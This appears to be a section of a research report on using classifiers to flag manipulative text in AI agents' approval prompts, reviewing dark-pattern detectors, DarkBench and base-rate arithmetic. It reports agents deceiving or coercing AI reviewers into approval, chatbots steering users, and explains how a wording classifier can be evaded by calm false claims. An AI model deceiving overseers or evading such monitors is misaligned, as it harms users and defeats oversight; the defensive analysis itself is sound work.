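Before showing an approval prompt, a host could also use a classifier to check whether the text supplied by the agent or the tool's supplier is manipulative, whereas an automated reviewer judges the action. No published study appears to have tested such a classifier on real approval prompts. The available evidence comes from shopping sites, chatbot conversations, arguments between agents and tool descriptions.

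### How a classifier learns from examples

Developers start with texts that people have labeled as manipulative or honest. They take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and add a final layer that turns its representation of a text into a score between 0 and 1. Then they fine-tune the model, adjusting it until the manipulative examples score high and the honest ones score low. The classifier flags any text that scores above a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more honest text.

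Much of the early work used the dark patterns from the 2019 crawl of shopping sites. Yada and colleagues took the 1,178 distinct texts that remained after cleaning and added an equal number of ordinary texts, drawn at random from a pool of 14,208 from the same sites. They trained each model on four-fifths of the combined set, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every text had been tested. A fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa did best.

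| Measure | Definition | Result for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of manipulative texts that the classifier flags | 96.7% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that really are manipulative | 98.4% |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest texts that the classifier flags | About 1.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all texts that it labels correctly | 97.5% |

The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate, but because the set is balanced, the precision and recall imply a rate of about 1.6%. The balance also inflates the precision. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 223 of the 14,208 ordinary texts in the whole pool, and its precision would fall from 98% to about 84%.

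The task was also fairly easy. A much simpler method, logistic regression on word counts, reached 96.1% accuracy. The ordinary texts included "International Shipping Policy" and "Clothes, Shoes & Accessories", which are easy to tell from a countdown. Shops also repeat many messages with only the numbers changed, so some test texts probably resembled training texts.

Yada, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?*, used two methods to estimate how much each word contributed to a similar classifier's scores. Words about stock, popularity and deadlines ranked high, including "few", "purchased", "limited" and "expire". So did "yes" and "no", perhaps because of buttons that shame the user for refusing an offer. "Port" also ranked high despite having no obvious link to manipulation, which suggests that the classifier had also picked up chance patterns in the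 data.

In *Unmasking Dark Patterns*, Ramteke, Tembhurne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model BERT to sort shopping text into seven kinds of dark pattern and an eighth category for ordinary text. They reported 96% test accuracy, but this figure matches the validation accuracy after the last round of training, so it may come from data they used to tune the model.

They give no precision or recall for the separate categories, and a classifier with high overall accuracy can still fail completely on rare ones. Hidden costs, for example, hardly appeared in the 2019 crawl. Their examples also show that the results depend heavily on the threshold. "Hurry! Only 2 left in stock" scored 98% for scarcity. A harmless sentence about friends planning to buy discounted shoes scored 32% for social proof, the category for claims about what other people do, so a threshold of 30% would have flagged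 it.

### Detectors based on large language models

Many newer detectors use a large language model without fine-tuning it. The developer writes definitions of the dark patterns into a prompt and asks the model to apply them. This makes it easy to add a category, but the results so far are uneven.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) studied website dark patterns that mislead agents, and used a second language model to detect them in screenshots and text. Whichever model it used, the detector found at least one dark pattern in 63% or more of the tasks that contained any. Its accuracy on individual steps ranged from 32% to 71%. Per-step accuracy is more relevant to approval prompts, because a host has to judge each prompt as it appears.

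Detectors work best when the evidence is visible on the screen. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) compared an agent's findings with 100 human-checked samples. The agent detected pages that added unnecessary steps to a process with 95.2% precision and 90.9% recall. It detected contradictions in the text with high precision but only moderate recall. It had the most trouble with patterns that appear only when someone uses the page.

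Conversations are harder to judge. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that tells users which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. It got this information from the chatbot's own plan, which a real host wouldn't have. When the researchers tried an independent classifier instead, its agreement with the correct labels was below 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

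Software can still pick up signals that people miss. In the pilot for *RogueAI* (2026), people who talked to two agents picked out the deceptive one 56.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical model that used only the agents' word counts, hedging words, question marks and ellipses was right 75.6% of the time. But the model always compared two agents, one of which was deceptive, whereas a host has to judge a single text that is probably honest. These signals would also be easy to remove, since none of them is necessarily connected to whether a statement is true.

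### Benchmarks of manipulative model output

A benchmark that measures how often models produce manipulative text needs a classifier to label the answers. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 14 chatbot models 660 prompts written to elicit six kinds of dark pattern, and reported dark patterns in 48% of the responses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were adversarial, so the figure doesn't show how often current models manipulate people in ordinary use.

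The result also depends on which model does the labeling. The 48% matches GPT-4o's labels. On the same responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro found dark patterns in 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%.

The researchers compared these labels with human labels on 1,680 examples. Agreement was nearly perfect for harmful content, with kappa between 0.90 and 0.98. It was much weaker for "sneaking", where a chatbot changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarize.

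| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on sneaking (kappa) | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Responses labeled as sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% |

GPT-4o found 95% of the sneaking that people found, but its other agreement figures imply that people rejected about a third of its sneaking labels. This matters for approval prompts because sneaking is the category closest to an agent misdescribing its own action.

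DarkBench doesn't cover false urgency, fake scarcity or confirmshaming, and only partly covers false claims about other people's views. Kran and colleagues left these out because they considered them rare or hard to measure in chatbot answers. An agent that needs approval to finish its task has more reason to use them, so a model's low DarkBench score is weak evidence that it will write honest approval prompts.

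*CogManip* (2026) covers longer conversations, in which manipulation may develop over several turns. A language model scores each conversation on 15 dimensions, such as making the user dependent on the AI or pretending to share the user's goals, for a total between 0 and 150. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings. The total can help compare models, but a host would still have to decide what score justifies interrupting someone.

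### Labels for persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith and colleagues applied their labeling scheme to conversations that more closely resemble approval prompts, in which one AI agent tried to get another, such as a code reviewer, to approve a proposal. The study distinguishes three kinds of influence (persuasion, deception and coercion), and a language model labels specific techniques of each.

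| Category | What the scheme labels | What it lists but doesn't label |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, earlier commitments, flattery, favors, scarcity, common practice or group identity, and the use of mental biases | Nothing |
| Deception | False statements about the facts or about the agent's own abilities | Omission, hidden aims, and true statements meant to mislead |
| Coercion | Threats to the reviewer or a third party, punishment, and escalation | Manufactured time pressure, shifting blame, appeals over the reviewer's head, and offers to undo harm |

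The scheme excludes jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) because other researchers have studied it extensively. For approval prompts, the more serious gap is that the scheme doesn't cover omitted information. It also covers invented deadlines only partly. An invented deadline could count as an appeal to scarcity, or as a false statement if the documents contradict it, but the scheme has no working label for time pressure.

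A statement counts as false only if the documents in the test contradict it. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it misses important claims. In the code reviews, most approvals that didn't involve a false statement relied partly on claims about the system's setup that the agent couldn't have known to be true. The reviewing model repeated these claims as facts, and the scheme counted none of them as false.

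To validate the labels, 247 people rated 300 conversations. They agreed with the model on 75% of the yes-or-no questions about what had happened, such as whether the agent made a threat. This is only moderate agreement (kappa 0.45), but two people rating the same conversation agreed with each other less often, 68% of the time (kappa 0.27). When both people gave the same answer, it matched the model's on 84% of these questions.

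Some labels were less reliable than others. People rejected about a third of the findings the model had labeled as exploiting biases, applying group pressure or using an earlier commitment. A separate audit of 104 conversations found that 23% of the false-statement flags were wrong. Smith and colleagues then corrected for the most common errors, such as treating an agent as dishonest for passing on a tool's output.

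Disagreement between people limits what any classifier can achieve. If two careful readers can't agree on whether a sentence is manipulative, a single label can't be a reliable standard for judging software. Developers could limit the data to examples where several people agreed, but the test would then leave out the ambiguous cases that a real host would have to handle.

### Classifying what a tool does

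Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's name, description and accepted arguments, then labels what the tool can do, such as sending, spending or deleting. The host can then apply a user's rule, such as "never delete anything", to tools from many suppliers. The classifier doesn't look for manipulative wording, but it shows how well a language model can work out a tool's consequences from the supplier's text.

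Three people labeled 120 real tools. Yan used 20 of them to refine the classifier's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The classifier gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the test tools and matched the main action for 90.0%. The test set was chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the classifier might do better on a typical selection.

In a simulation where the user had forbidden one type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because the classifier made many of its mistakes with high confidence. When Yan ran the classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

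These errors occurred with ordinary descriptions. Yan didn't test descriptions that were deliberately misleading or contained hidden instructions for the classifier, and concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. The people who labeled the tools saw only the text that the classifier saw and never ran the tools, so a false description could have misled both them and the classifier.

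### Why most alerts could be wrong

Precision depends on how common manipulation is, so a classifier that does well on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose one approval prompt in 200 is manipulative, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Of 10,000 prompts, 50 are manipulative, and the classifier flags about 48 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 honest prompts, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

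In general, if *m* is the share of prompts that are manipulative, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate:

precision = *mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

| Share of prompts that are manipulative | Alerts per 1,000 prompts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 95 | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 55 | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 | 1% |

The one-in-200 figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real share, but most alerts will be false whenever the problem is rare enough. At one in 200, a developer who sees 50 prompts a day would get two or three alerts a day, and only about one correct alert every four days. After a few weeks, the developer could reasonably start ignoring the alerts, and the classifier would have added to the fatigue it was meant to reduce.

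The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for half the alerts to be correct. Even the best shopping classifier has a false-positive rate of 1.6%. If that rate and its 96.7% recall carried over to approval prompts, about 24% of its alerts would be correct.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulative prompts. A host could instead run the classifier only on prompts for serious actions. That would cut the number of alerts, but it would improve precision only if manipulation were more common among those prompts.

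### What the wording can't show

A 5% false-positive rate may be optimistic for a classifier trained on shopping text, because approval prompts use some of the same words for honest purposes. For example, "Only Dana will have access, and it will expire on Friday" carefully describes a limited permission, but it contains "only" and "expire", which are both on the 2024 list of words that raised the score. Nobody has tested how often this would cause a false alarm. Developers could add honest approval prompts to the training data, but they would first need a labeled set.

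Some honest requests are also urgent. A text classifier can recognize that a sentence mentions a deadline, but it can't find out whether the deadline is real. In their 2024 study, Yada and colleagues describe a shopping site with a countdown that offered a discount for six minutes. They could tell it was misleading because it restarted when they reloaded the page. The wording would have been the same if the offer had really ended.

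If a host's classifier reacts to exclamation marks and talk of deadlines, an attacker can leave them out and keep the false claim. This may make the claim more convincing, since a calm sentence looks more like something the host would write. Retraining the classifier on new examples helps for a while, but the attacker can adapt again.

The hardest case is a false description that applies no pressure, such as the "Save draft" button that Irshad and colleagues linked to a money transfer. The same label would be accurate on a button that does save a draft. Because the labels are identical, a classifier that reads only the label must give both buttons the same score, so it either misses the fraud or flags every legitimate "Save draft" button too. A larger model or more training data can't change that.

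Some evidence suggests that false statements also work better than open pressure, at least against AI reviewers. In the oversight tests by Smith and colleagues, telling an agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, while telling it to coerce raised them by 6. Part of the gap arose because some models refused to make threats. But when the reviewing models rejected a proposal after a threat, they usually wrote that the threat had no bearing on their decision. They were much worse at resisting false claims. A classifier that catches threats and flattery could therefore do well on a benchmark but miss false claims, which may do the most damage.

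### Comparing the text with the tool call

Unlike a classifier that takes only the text as input, the host can check the text against the tool call, add what the text leaves out and mark the remaining claims as unverified. The table shows these steps for an invented description of the request to share brochure files with Dana.

| The agent's text | The tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll share the files with dana@example.com" | Recipient: dana@example.com | Match |
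| "She'll be able to view them" | Access level: edit | Contradiction |
| No mention of how many files | 14 files | The host adds the number |
| "The print slot closes at five" | Nothing about a deadline | Unverified |

The agent's text isn't pushy, so a classifier for manipulative wording would probably pass it. The comparison finds the important error whether or not the agent made it on purpose.

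Ordinary code can compare an address or an amount exactly if the text gives it in a recognizable form. A looser statement such as "this only tidies up the folder" needs a language model to interpret it, which reintroduces some errors. The false-statement labels in the study of agents came from a similar comparison between an agent's claims and a set of documents, and the audit found that many of the labels were wrong. The host's comparison would be easier because a tool call is shorter and more structured than a policy document, but the host should still give firm verdicts only on exact mismatches.

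Comparing an agent's description with its tool call can expose a false description, but it can't establish that the action is safe. If a hostile web page persuades an agent to pay the wrong account, and the agent describes that payment accurately, the description and the call will match. If the call runs a script, there may also be no way to tell from the call what will happen.

### Warning, rewriting or hiding

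When a host finds suspicious text, it can warn the user, rewrite the text in neutral language or hide it. The best evidence on warnings comes from *AI Watchdog*, which tested a live detector on 150 people. Participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them in 10 of its 28 turns. A language model checked each turn, and when it detected a dark pattern, an animated dog barked and invited the user to reflect.

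These warnings reduced the share of steered suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply before continuing, the share was 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from the share with no warnings or with simple warnings. A briefing on dark patterns before the conversation didn't reliably reduce the share either.

So a warning can help, but people still followed more than half of the suggestions. Although they could flag any message, 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. The warnings appear to have changed what some people did without making them better at recognizing manipulation.

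More than a third of the turns in the experiment were also scripted to manipulate, far more than a user of an honest agent would see, so even a mediocre detector would have been right fairly often. The result doesn't show how people would respond after weeks of mostly false alerts. The suggestions were not approval prompts either, since choosing the wrong hotel in a study has no real consequences.

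Rewriting a manipulative prompt in neutral wording would remove the pressure without showing the user a warning. But a model that sees only the text can't correct a false statement, and may make it more believable by stating it calmly. The model could also introduce errors. When the DarkBench models rephrased a statement, even the labeler that reported the least sneaking (changing the original meaning) found it in about half of the responses. Current models may do better, but writing the neutral version from the tool call, as a trusted card does, is safer.

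A host that hides all text written by the agent and the supplier doesn't need a classifier, so it has no false alarms and the attacker gains nothing by changing the wording. However, the user also loses honest explanations, including true deadlines. A warning label beside the text would keep those explanations, but it would probably do little for a person like the trusting approver that Kodathala and colleagues simulated, who believed the agent's text even when the same card showed the facts.

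A classifier could still help a host decide which explanations to hide. Mistakes would matter less here than with a warning, because a false alarm would only collapse an honest explanation. The user could still open it, and the card would still show the facts of the call. A miss would matter more than a false alarm, since the user might assume the host had approved any explanation left visible.

Classifiers may be most useful before any approval prompt appears. A company that runs a directory of tools could scan each supplier's description when it arrives and whenever it changes, and have someone read the ones the classifier flags. With a 5% false-positive rate, 1,000 honest descriptions would produce about 50 false alarms. One reviewer could compare those 50 descriptions with what the tools do, and users would never see the false alarms.
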